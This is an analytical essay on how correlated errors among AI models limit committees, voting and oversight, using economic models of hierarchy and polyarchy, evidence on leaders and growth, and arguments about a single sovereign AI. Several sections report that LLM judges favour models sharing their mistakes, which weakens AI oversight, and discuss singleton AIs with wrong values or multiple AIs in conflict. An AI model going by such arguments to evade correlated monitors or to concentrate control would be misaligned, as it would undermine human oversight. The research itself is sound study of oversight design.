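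Models from different families were less alike but far from independent. Among the open-weight models, the average latent correlation between families was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, though the middle 90% of these correlations ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. With a correlation of 0.24, a majority vote among a very large number of deciders, each 80% accurate, would make about a fifth as many errors as a single decider. With a correlation of 0.85, it would make 90% as many.

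Choosing models from different families did not clearly reduce shared mistakes. In the raw figures for bad cases, pairs from the same family were less correlated (0.48) than pairs from different families (0.60), but the two groups also differed in size and ability. Adjusting for ability and task left no statistically clear difference. Knowing who developed each model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring which models fail together.

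Enlarging the committee from 3 models to 25 lowered the average loss by about 11% to 21% in three of the tasks but raised it slightly in the maths task, where many of the small models did little better than chance.

Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations helps in choosing how many approvals a committee should require. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of the cases and tested their rules on the other half, using five values for the ratio of expected losses to expected gains, from one quarter to four. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold from this ratio and the models' error rates, while still assuming independence, lowered the loss to 52.50. Including the correlations lowered it further, to 50.77.

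The total reduction was 15.7%, and about 82% of it came from taking costs into account. An organisation that uses majority voting by default could therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations. But correlation mattered for predicting how well a committee would do. The model that included it explained 97% of the variation in losses on the test cases, compared with 84% for the model that assumed independence.

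These results may not carry over to other decisions, because the test cases came from the same four sets of questions as the cases used for estimation. The correlation can't be estimated for a model that approves or rejects nearly everything. The statistical method needed frequent corrections, including adjustments to about three-quarters of the correlation tables for individual committees. The figure of about 0.6 between families comes only from open-weight models, some of them very small.

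The one-word answers may also have made the models seem more alike than they would be in normal use. When Li and Hai let 11 open-weight models reason before answering, the models' average correlation on bad cases appeared to fall in all four tasks, although the change in maths was uncertain. The eight commercial models showed no clear change in the two tasks with enough data.

### Evidence from other tests

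Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

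This shows that the models were not just guessing when they were wrong, but it is not an error correlation in the sense of r, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern more strongly, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting often failed to select that answer.

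Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms rated the same applicants for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% had none. Some of that increase is reasonable, because firms that all judged perfectly would also reject the same people. But applicants did not get the twenty separate chances that a polyarchy of independent firms would offer, and the same could happen when principals rely on the same AI.

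Shared errors also weaken the second check in a hierarchy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a larger model in another family, although the larger model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller one 41%.

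A group of correlated judges is sometimes described by its effective size, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. If n judges have an average vote correlation of r, the effective size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r, however many judges there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. In the main dataset, the average vote correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. That corresponds to a latent correlation of roughly 0.6, close to Li and Hai's figure for models from different families.

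Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimated that the main panel would have scored about 94% if its members' errors had been independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap.

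The effective size describes how much information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. It can also mislead when only some of the judges share a weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, altered the answer key for a set of comparisons so that the answers favoured by one group of judges were more often wrong. The average correlation fell, so the ten judges looked more independent, but their majority decisions had become less reliable. Li and Hai's simplest model has a single shared component, so it can't represent a group like this.

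### Unanimous approval as a warning

Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

When deciders make the same mistakes, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence that a project is good than a nearly unanimous one. Suppose nine deciders each independently approve 75% of good projects. They all mistakenly approve the same 5% of bad projects, and each independently approves 20% of the other bad projects. All nine then approve 7.5% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is only 1.5 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. Exactly eight approve 22.5% of good projects but only about 0.002% of bad ones, because a single dissenting vote rules out the shared mistake.

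Li and Hai show that this can happen when deciders share more errors on bad projects than on good ones. No k-of-n rule can handle this well, since a rule that accepts a project with eight approvals must also accept one with nine. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of AI agents, advises organisations to watch for unanimous agreement in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. But the example is extreme, and in Kohli's data the panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous than it was overall.

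### Do more capable models err more alike?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI deciders do make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after accounting for shared developers, similar size and, where known, the same underlying design. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found that agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce rose with ability, and that harder questions explained little of the rise. Both papers used multiple-choice questions, and neither could show what caused the pattern.

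Hossain and colleagues tested newer models as judges that had to choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of this skill, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the answer key 92% of the time on average, and their vote correlation was 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The gap is larger in latent correlations, at roughly 0.85 against 0.3. The three leading models come from different companies, so using several suppliers did not make their errors independent.

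Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, accurate models will all choose the right answer and all be marked wrong. If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, models that score 92% and make completely independent mistakes would appear to have a vote correlation of about 0.43. For models that score 66%, the correlation would be only about 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key had a small effect, but they reported this check for their open-weight judges, where the effect would be small anyway. The rise in similarity with ability is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

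Using a different kind of AI judge does not necessarily prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a separate kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The paper mentions shared training and unstated human grading conventions among the possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that capable models fail together more often. On RewardBench, any two of the three leading models were both wrong on about 5% of response pairs, while two of the small models were both wrong on about 16%. Correlation shows how little a second opinion adds, whatever the first judge's error rate. If the bell-curve model holds, voting among an unlimited number of judges like the three leading models would lower the error rate from 8% to about 6%. For judges like the small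 models, it would fall from 34% to about 23%, a much larger gain that would still leave them far less accurate.

Mixing strong and weak models therefore has a drawback, because independence is useful only if the additional judges are good enough. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five small ones, the effective size of the group rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined group's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models alone and 93.3% for the three from different companies.

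### Do models share mistakes about values?

The tasks so far mostly have checkable answers, so they can't show whether models share errors in their values. Measuring those errors would require knowing which values are correct. The available evidence instead covers how similar models' values are to one another's and to people's, which is easier to measure.

Hossain and colleagues come closest to measuring errors. They also used 300 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences made for safety training. The three leading models matched the human choice 71% of the time, and their votes had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote matched it only 68% of the time, slightly worse than relying on one of the models at random. But a "mistake" here means disagreeing with the people who labelled the data, who may have been careless or had unusual preferences.

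For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 dilemmas about work, money, study, relationships and ethics from Reddit, and wrote possible responses that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. They then recorded how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. For every pair of models, the correlation between these frequencies was between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

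This probably overstates the contrast between the models and the people. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000 questions in five different wordings, so chance affected the people's profiles much more. Two models could also match in how often they chose each value overall but disagree about particular dilemmas. The models' average profile was almost the same as the people's, with a correlation of 0.99. The models were all close to this human average, while individual people differed from it.

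Other tests found larger differences. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models from six developers how wrong various acts were, such as cheating in an exam or disobeying a parent. Developers' models differed systematically in how much weight they gave to care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns. But almost every developer's larger, more capable models were further from the average American's answers than its smaller ones, and in the same direction, with more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. Kirgis describes the results as preliminary because the samples of questions and answers were small.

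The models also seem to draw on fewer values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) sorted the reasons that people and models gave for their judgments of moral dilemmas into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of the people's.

These findings suggest that different models would often weigh a moral question in similar ways, but they don't show that the shared weighting is wrong. A model that gives less weight to loyalty than the average American does may be making a mistake or avoiding one. If it is a mistake, asking several models probably wouldn't reveal it, because most of them would make it too.

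## What changes when the mistake is about values?

In the models, deciders want the same things and differ only in judgment. In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz grant that, in an abstract sense, one could describe differences in judgment as differences in preference. But people who differ only in judgment would agree if they could share everything they knew, whereas people with different values could still disagree.

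Value errors also recur across decisions. Suppose a decider considers 100 proposals to cut a factory's costs by polluting a river, all of which do more harm than good. If the decider cares about the river but has an independent 20% chance of misjudging each proposal, it will probably accept between 12 and 28. If it instead judges every proposal accurately but has a 20% chance of placing no value on the river, it will accept either none or all 100. The average is 20 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 4 in the first and 40 in the second.

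If the two deciders err independently, adding a second approval lowers the average number of bad proposals accepted to 4 out of 100 for both errors of judgment and value errors. Errors of judgment let about four bad proposals go ahead, whereas with value errors there is a 4% chance that all 100 do.

Experience is also less likely to correct a value error. A decider who cares about the river and misjudged a proposal will see the dead fish and become stricter, but one who doesn't care will see the lower costs and count the proposal as a success. Sah points out that people also have biases they may not notice, such as overestimating their own abilities. Like value errors, such biases recur, but people may discover them when the results are disappointing.

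### Three meanings of "wrong values"

How far the models still apply depends on what makes a set of values wrong. On one view, there are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone thinks. Every project then has a true value, as the models require, and a value error is a misjudgment that affects many projects at once. A committee can reduce such errors if its members are right more often than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes. If they are wrong more often than right about a moral question, a majority vote makes errors more likely. Nobody can measure the members' error rates, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

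Another view is that values are wrong if people would reject them after more time, information and argument. A decider is then predicting what people would conclude, and later opinion gives some evidence of whether the prediction was right. This is a reason to keep decisions reversible, so that people can undo the ones they come to regret. But later opinion is a fair test only if the decider hasn't shaped it. Sah cites research in which people who discussed data distorted their interpretations to fit the group's, even when conforming earned them no money. People may also still disagree after reflecting, in which case a project has no single true value.

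The parties may also want different things without anyone's values being wrong. A project can then be good for one party and bad for another, so "wrongful acceptance" has no meaning for the group as a whole. A hierarchy gives each party a veto, and a polyarchy lets each party impose its projects on the others. Choosing between them becomes a problem of bargaining or voting.

Suppose a project would give one party a gain of 3 and another a loss of 1. Under a hierarchy, the second party will veto it unless the first pays compensation, and any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. Suppose instead that the first party would gain 1 and the second would lose 3. Under a polyarchy, the project will go ahead unless the second party pays the first to drop it. If the parties can bargain easily, the same projects go ahead under both architectures, and the only difference is who pays whom. If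 they can't, the hierarchy blocks the first project and the polyarchy allows the second.

Majority voting can also fail to settle a disagreement about values. Suppose three parties must choose between a road, a school and a park. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers the school, then the park, then the road, and the third prefers the park, then the road, then the school. Two of the three prefer the road to the school, two prefer the school to the park, and two prefer the park to the road. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another, however well informed the voters are.

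Even a difference in emphasis can change how people vote. Suppose a committee of three requires two approvals, and each member's evidence favours 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Two members put expected losses at twice expected gains, while the third, who cares more about the people harmed, puts losses at ten times gains. The third member's vote matters only when the other two disagree. In that case, even if the third member's own evidence is favourable, only two of the three judgments favour the project, which justifies approval only if expected losses are below 4.6 times expected gains. The third member therefore does best by rejecting everything.

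The committee then accepts only the projects that both other members approve, which are 49% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones. If all three members voted honestly, it would accept 78.4% of the good ones and 10.4% of the bad ones. The proof that members should vote honestly under the best rule assumes that they have the same objectives.

### Authority divided among few or many leaders

Sah's 1991 model of political authority deals with leaders who differ in ability, but it also applies to leaders who differ in values, provided there is a common standard for judging the results. Sah calls anyone with significant authority over a society a "preceptor", such as a political leader, a planner or an elite official. A more centralised society has fewer preceptors. Nobody can fully observe their abilities before they take power. Their combined performance in each period affects how much capital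 the society has at the start of the next, including people's skills as well as buildings and machines.

Sah compares this capital to a fortune divided among investment managers. He assumes that the managers come at random from one pool, act independently and manage equal shares, and that replacing one manager with two equally able ones, each managing half the money, doesn't change the chances of any return. Under these assumptions, the average result is the same for few managers as for many, but results vary more with few because each one's ability affects a larger part of the fortune. Sah gives Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Idi Amin in Uganda as examples of the leaders a centralised society may get.

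A leader's values fit this model well because they affect every decision the leader makes. But different leaders may have similar values, so their results may not be independent. Let s² be the variance of the result when one decider controls everything, N the number of deciders with equal shares, and r the correlation between any two deciders' results. The variance of the combined result is

[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

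The left-hand side adds up each decider's variance and the covariance of every pair, then divides by N² because each decider has 1/N of the total. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s².

| Number of deciders | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

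The average judgment of ten independent deciders has a tenth of one decider's variance. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten still has 64% of that variance, and the average of a hundred has 60%. Adding deciders cannot reduce the variance below r·s², where r is the correlation and s² is one decider's variance, because that part comes from what the deciders have in common. Language models from different families had a latent correlation of about 0.6 on questions with checkable answers, but the correlation for value errors is unknown.

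### When a wider spread matters

Someone who cared only about the average result would have no reason to prefer many leaders to few. The spread of results matters if a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good.

Dividing control among leaders can raise average wellbeing when resources have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less to people's wellbeing. Suppose a leader who controls all the resources is equally likely to produce 100 units or nothing, and wellbeing is the square root of the number of units. Average wellbeing is then 5. If two independent leaders each control half of the resources, and each is equally likely to produce 50 units or nothing, average wellbeing is about 6, although the average number of units is still 50. People may also be risk-averse and accept a lower average for a more predictable result.

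A third possibility is a threshold below which a society can't easily recover. Sah's example is a country whose credit rating collapses. It may have to shelve projects and pay very high interest for years, and its industry and banks may suffer lasting damage. He argues that one bad dictator can push a society below such a threshold within a few periods, and that this can outweigh the benefits of centralisation.

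To see how much dividing authority helps, suppose that results follow a bell curve and that a society is ruined if its result is more than 2s below average, where s is the standard deviation of one leader's results. A single leader ruins the society 2.3% of the time. Ten leaders whose results have a correlation of 0.6 ruin it 0.6% of the time, and ten independent leaders almost never do. Real results may include more disasters than a bell curve does, so the estimate for independent leaders is probably too optimistic.

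Thresholds can also favour concentrating power. If a society is already failing, and only a result at least one standard deviation above average would save it, a single leader succeeds 16% of the time, while ten independent leaders whose results are averaged succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

If the parties want different things, there is no common scale on which to measure the spread, but each party can still compare its own prospects. Suppose one of ten parties will gain control of everything, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each party then gets a tenth of the resources on average, the same as under an equal split. A party with diminishing returns to resources would prefer the guaranteed tenth.

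### Managers who choose their successors

A bad leader's influence can continue after the leader has gone. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, model organisations in which the boss appoints the next boss and all the next subordinates. A good manager chooses a good successor with probability q₁, and a bad manager does so with a lower probability, q₂. In the long run, the average share of good managers is

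q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂),

whatever the size of the organisations.

Suppose a good manager has an 80% chance of choosing a good successor (q₁) and a bad manager has a 40% chance (q₂), so that two-thirds of managers are good in the long run. If 100 managers each choose only their own successor, the number of good successors averages 67, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If one boss appoints all 100, the average is still 67, but the standard deviation is 19.3 because a good boss appoints about 80 good managers and a bad one about 40.

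With these numbers, a run of bad bosses lasts 2.5 generations on average. If good bosses chose good successors 95% of the time and bad bosses did so only 5% of the time, a run of bad bosses would average 20 generations. Succession by values may be closer to the second case, because a leader can deliberately choose a successor who shares their values. Decentralised managers have runs of bad successors too, but these usually occur at different times in different places.

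Whether the wider spread lowers output depends on how the managers' work combines. Sah and Stiglitz find that the centralised economy produces less on average if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and more if good managers make one another more productive, so that each adds more than the last. Even then, people who are risk-averse enough may prefer the decentralised economy.

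Sah and Stiglitz also consider two managers who choose projects as well as successors, with a hierarchy in the centralised economy and a polyarchy in the decentralised one. Half the projects are good, and gains and losses are equal. If good and bad managers accept the same share of projects, the decentralised economy earns more when that share is below one half and less when it is above. The threshold is the same for two deciders with fixed error rates, so in this case how managers choose successors doesn't affect which structure earns more.

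### Does concentration allow more careful selection?

An old argument for centralised authority is that a society will choose its leaders more carefully if it has only a few. Sah cites the Chinese bureaucracy, which for more than two thousand years selected a very small group of officials by elaborate examinations, with emperors sometimes examining the candidates themselves. Britain also chose small, elite civil services to rule its colonies.

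Sah agrees that choosing leaders on merit is better than choosing them through bribery or nepotism, but doubts that it can do much for centralised societies. Once people learn how an examination works, more of those who pass do so because they could afford coaching. The qualities a society needs in its leaders also change faster than its methods of selection, and nobody can fully foresee what they will be. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include some with the qualities needed.

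Suppose, in the bell-curve example, that careful selection raises a single leader's expected result without changing the spread. It would have to raise that result by half a standard deviation to make one leader as safe as ten leaders with a correlation of 0.6, and by more than four standard deviations to match ten independent leaders. The argument for careful selection is therefore much stronger if the leaders who would otherwise share power are alike.

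Selecting for values is probably harder than selecting for ability. An examination can test whether a candidate knows the law, but a candidate can hide bad values until after the appointment. If the parties want different things, they will also disagree about which candidate has the right values.

Centralisation may also make coordination easier. Lenin hoped that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners expected collective farming to bring gains from coordination and scale. Sah argues that delays and communication errors limit these gains.

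### Evidence from countries

In an informal reading of postwar history, Sah observed that most developing countries had highly centralised governments and that, with a handful of exceptions, they had performed poorly. He was responding to the common claim that South Korea and Singapore prove that rapid development requires centralised authority. He also thought that the wide variation in how centralised economies perform could help explain why the Soviet economy did well in some periods and badly overall.

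Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested the conjecture with data. They found that growth varied more under autocracy, both between countries and within the same country over time. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to the Econlib blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, they found that the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies.

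These differences may have other causes, because countries that are stable for unrelated reasons may be more likely to become democracies. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, tried to allow for this. For each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, they measured the volatility of each country's annual growth and compared countries that were democracies throughout the decade with all others. After they adjusted for factors such as geography, religion and legal origin, volatility was lower in democracies in every decade, by between 0.19 and 0.54 of its standard deviation across countries.

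Millemaci and colleagues then used differences in countries' exposure to the medieval Church's marriage rules to estimate democracy's effect on volatility. These rules may have encouraged participatory government by weakening powerful kin groups, and they might have affected volatility only through democracy. This method also pointed to lower volatility in democracies in every decade, but when the researchers left out high-income countries, the result was statistically clear only in the 1980s and 1990s.

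Ponczek and Mattos (2009), in *Institutions and economic volatility*, found, however, that the more centralised former European colonies were no more volatile than the democratic ones, after separating the effect of democracy from that of the risk that the state will seize private property. Insecure property may therefore explain some of the volatility that other researchers attribute to autocracy. But insecure property may also be one of the ways in which concentrated power causes volatility, in which case controlling for it would hide part of the effect Sah had in mind.

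Sah's comparison assumes that few and many leaders do equally well on average. He didn't claim this is true of real societies, and for some autocracies it probably isn't. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared autocracies and democracies using eight GDP datasets and eight classifications of autocracies. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes, where power belongs to an individual more than to a party or other institution. Growth in dictatorships with stronger institutions was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. Blattman and colleagues link the shortfall to low private investment, poor public services and conflict, and they stress the incentives of leaders who depend on few supporters, which Sah's model leaves out.

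### What happens when a leader dies?

Comparisons between countries can't show whether leaders affect the economy, because bad economic conditions can also bring down a leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, addressed this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 suitable deaths.

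For each death, Jones and Olken compared the country's average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders didn't matter, these changes would vary no more than the usual changes in the same countries, but their variance was 31% higher. From this, they estimated that a leader whose quality is one standard deviation higher adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

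The estimate assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to their predecessor's. If leaders choose successors like themselves, the change after a death understates how much leaders differ. With a correlation of 0.4 between successive leaders, as in the example where good managers choose good successors 80% of the time and bad managers do so 40% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 1.9 points.

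Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others. After Mao's death, China's average growth rose from 1.7% a year to 5.9%, but across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero. This fits Sah's idea that a new leader is a fresh draw from the pool, as likely to be worse as better.

The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, although a sample of 57 deaths could easily miss a small one. They also ran the same test on periods five or six years before each death and found no unusual changes, which makes it less likely that the method produced the result.

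Growth figures can't show whether a leader failed through bad judgment or bad values. Mao's forced collectivisation of agriculture could have come from either. The role of values is clearer with Ayatollah Khomeini, who presented Iran's war with Iraq in strictly religious terms. Jones and Olken mention that this is said to have prevented peace negotiations for many years. Growth rose sharply after his death, but someone who shared his aims might not have considered the earlier losses a mistake.

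Autocrats also affect who decides after them. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, describes another study with Olken, which compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts the leader survived. When an autocrat died, transitions to democracy followed at three times the usual rate. The deaths of democratic leaders produced no such change in institutions.

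## What do the models say about one AI deciding everything?

In the models, a sovereign AI is a single decider, because its judgment alone settles whether a project goes ahead. It therefore lacks the main strength of a hierarchy, a higher bureau that can stop bad projects, and the main strength of a polyarchy, a rival firm that can accept good projects the first one rejected. Suppose the AI approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, like the deciders in the earlier example. A hierarchy of two such deciders would accept only 4% of the bad projects, and a polyarchy of two would reject only 9% of the good ones, compared with 30% for the AI.

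A single decider can still be the best arrangement if its judgment is good enough. The models can be used to estimate how good it would have to be, but they cover only mistakes of judgment and don't account for whether the AI's values are right.

### Why an AI's copies are not a hierarchy

A sovereign AI could run thousands of copies of itself and require several of them to approve a project before it went ahead. This would look like a hierarchy on an organisation chart, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, with an average latent correlation of 0.84 in Li and Hai's test.

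At a correlation of 0.84, two copies that must both approve would accept 62% of good projects and 14% of bad ones, while two independent deciders would accept 49% and 4%. If half the projects are good, and a good one gains 1 while a bad one loses 10, the two copies lose an average of 0.37 per project considered, while the two independent deciders gain 0.045.

Li and Hai gave every copy the same question. Copies might err more independently if each used different evidence or a different method, which would help with mistakes of judgment. But they would still share the same values, so adding more copies could not catch an error in those values.

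In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defend its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people, could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic. If the republic decided by majority vote, it would be a committee in the models. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold essentially the same values. Such a world would have many deciders, but they would share any value error, just as an AI's copies would.

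### How accurate would one AI have to be?

One AI would have to approve more than 78.4% of good projects and fewer than 10.4% of bad ones to make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a majority vote of three independent deciders like those in the earlier example. If each decider sees a project's true value plus bell-curve noise, the AI's noise would have to be about a third smaller than a committee member's.

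The AI would also have to adjust to the stakes. If expected losses were ten times expected gains, the committee would require all three approvals. It would then accept 34.3% of good projects and 0.8% of bad ones, and still make a profit. An AI that kept accepting 78.4% of good projects and 10.4% of bad ones would lose money. If it raised its threshold, it could accept 46% of good projects and 1.6% of bad ones, and earn slightly more than the committee.

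Larger committees are harder for a single decider to beat, and a large enough committee of independent deciders makes almost no mistakes. But when deciders share errors, the accuracy of their majority can't rise above a certain limit. The table uses the formula for that limit to show how accurate one decider must be to beat a majority of any number of others.

| Latent correlation between the others | Each is 70% accurate | Each is 80% accurate | Each is 90% accurate |
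|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 81% | 91% |

An AI that is right more than about 86% of the time would therefore beat any number of 80%-accurate deciders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation is 0.9, 81% is enough. The case for a single AI is strongest when everyone else would rely on nearly identical advisers.

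These thresholds can be met for some tasks. The machine alone did better than the hybrid confirmation tree in all six datasets used to test the tree. But the correlation of about 0.6 comes from language models answering questions with known answers. Nobody has measured the correlation for governments or companies making large decisions.

### Why better judgment doesn't correct the values

Every accuracy figure compares verdicts with right answers, such as records of whether defendants were arrested again. But whether a town should drain a marsh to build houses depends on how much the marsh matters, so an AI could predict every consequence correctly and still make the wrong decision.

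Better judgment can even make a value error more harmful. Suppose an AI places no value on a river and considers 100 proposals to cut costs by polluting it. It accepts 80 of them if it recognises a cost saving 80% of the time, and 99 if it recognises one 99% of the time.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or many, suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With one AI in charge, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many AIs, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer, unless the AIs fought long wars in which people became collateral damage.

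The argument relies on the AIs' values being independent draws. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent AIs does. If all ten had the same values because of similar training, the chance would be only 10%, and the risk of war might remain.

### What one decider can do that many can't

Some problems persist even if every decider judges perfectly. Suppose two states can each build a new weapon. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 3. If both do, each loses 2. Each state is better off building the weapon whatever the other does, so both build it and end up worse off than if neither had. A single decider who cared about both states would not build any.

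Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on problems of this kind. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even without a war, and a race to colonise space that would consume resources everyone could have used. It could stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. It could also treat a dangerous technology consistently. If many parties can each release the technology, one party's misjudgment is enough for that to happen, whereas a singleton makes one judgment for all.

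Sah and Stiglitz's models can't account for these benefits because they assume that the deciders share aims. In the arms race, each weapon benefits its builder by 1 and harms the other state by 3, so the two states disagree about whether it is a good project. Including coordination could therefore change a calculation that favours many deciders.

These benefits do not require a sovereign AI, though. Bostrom says any kind of singleton, including a democratic republic, could solve global coordination problems. In the example, an enforceable treaty would also be enough. A sovereign AI might be better at detecting cheating, but it would have to value both states' interests, which is the assumption in question.

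### Could one AI know enough?

An older objection to central decisions is that no single decider can know enough. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local, such as which lorries are travelling half empty, and can't reach a central planner in time. He also doubted that any one mind could process it all. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens both parts of the objection, because it can turn local know-how into data and process far more of it.

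The basic model has a headquarters and two branch managers, who each choose how much effort to put into the business. Contracts can't specify this effort in advance, so it depends on what each person expects to gain. A manager who owns a branch can keep running it if negotiations with headquarters fail, which makes the manager's effort more rewarding. If only the manager has the knowledge needed to run the branch, headquarters gains nothing from owning it, and the manager should own it.

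The result can change if the knowledge is transferable. Let λ be the factor by which coordinating both branches raises the value of a manager's effort. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could still obtain without headquarters. In the comparison of a manager's incentives, central ownership contributes λ/6 and separate ownership contributes 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so central ownership is sure to produce more if

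λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could obtain half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply the value of their effort by more than 2.5.

With N similar branches, of which headquarters can process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 branches and α is one half. If headquarters can process ten of them, central ownership does better when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 15. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Central ownership may also do better when these conditions fail.

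Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Their reasons for leaving some decisions to others are that AI may handle rare situations badly, that signals take time to travel, and that people may want a human judge or doctor. They expect the technical limits to matter in a shrinking share of the economy.

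In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that the same technology could move decisions the other way. He points out that a franchise's headquarters also has hard-to-copy knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to a restaurant owner, the owner may not need the franchise. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, noting that 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. He warns that wide access could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier.

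Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but expect the need for coordination to favour central control where branches depend heavily on one another. Which effect is stronger depends on who gets access to the best AI, and neither paper can settle that. The papers' disagreement is also about productivity. Everyone in the model benefits from the same output, and a real bakery chain loses customers if it bakes the wrong things. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a sovereign AI might know enough to decide well, but that would not show that it has the right goals.

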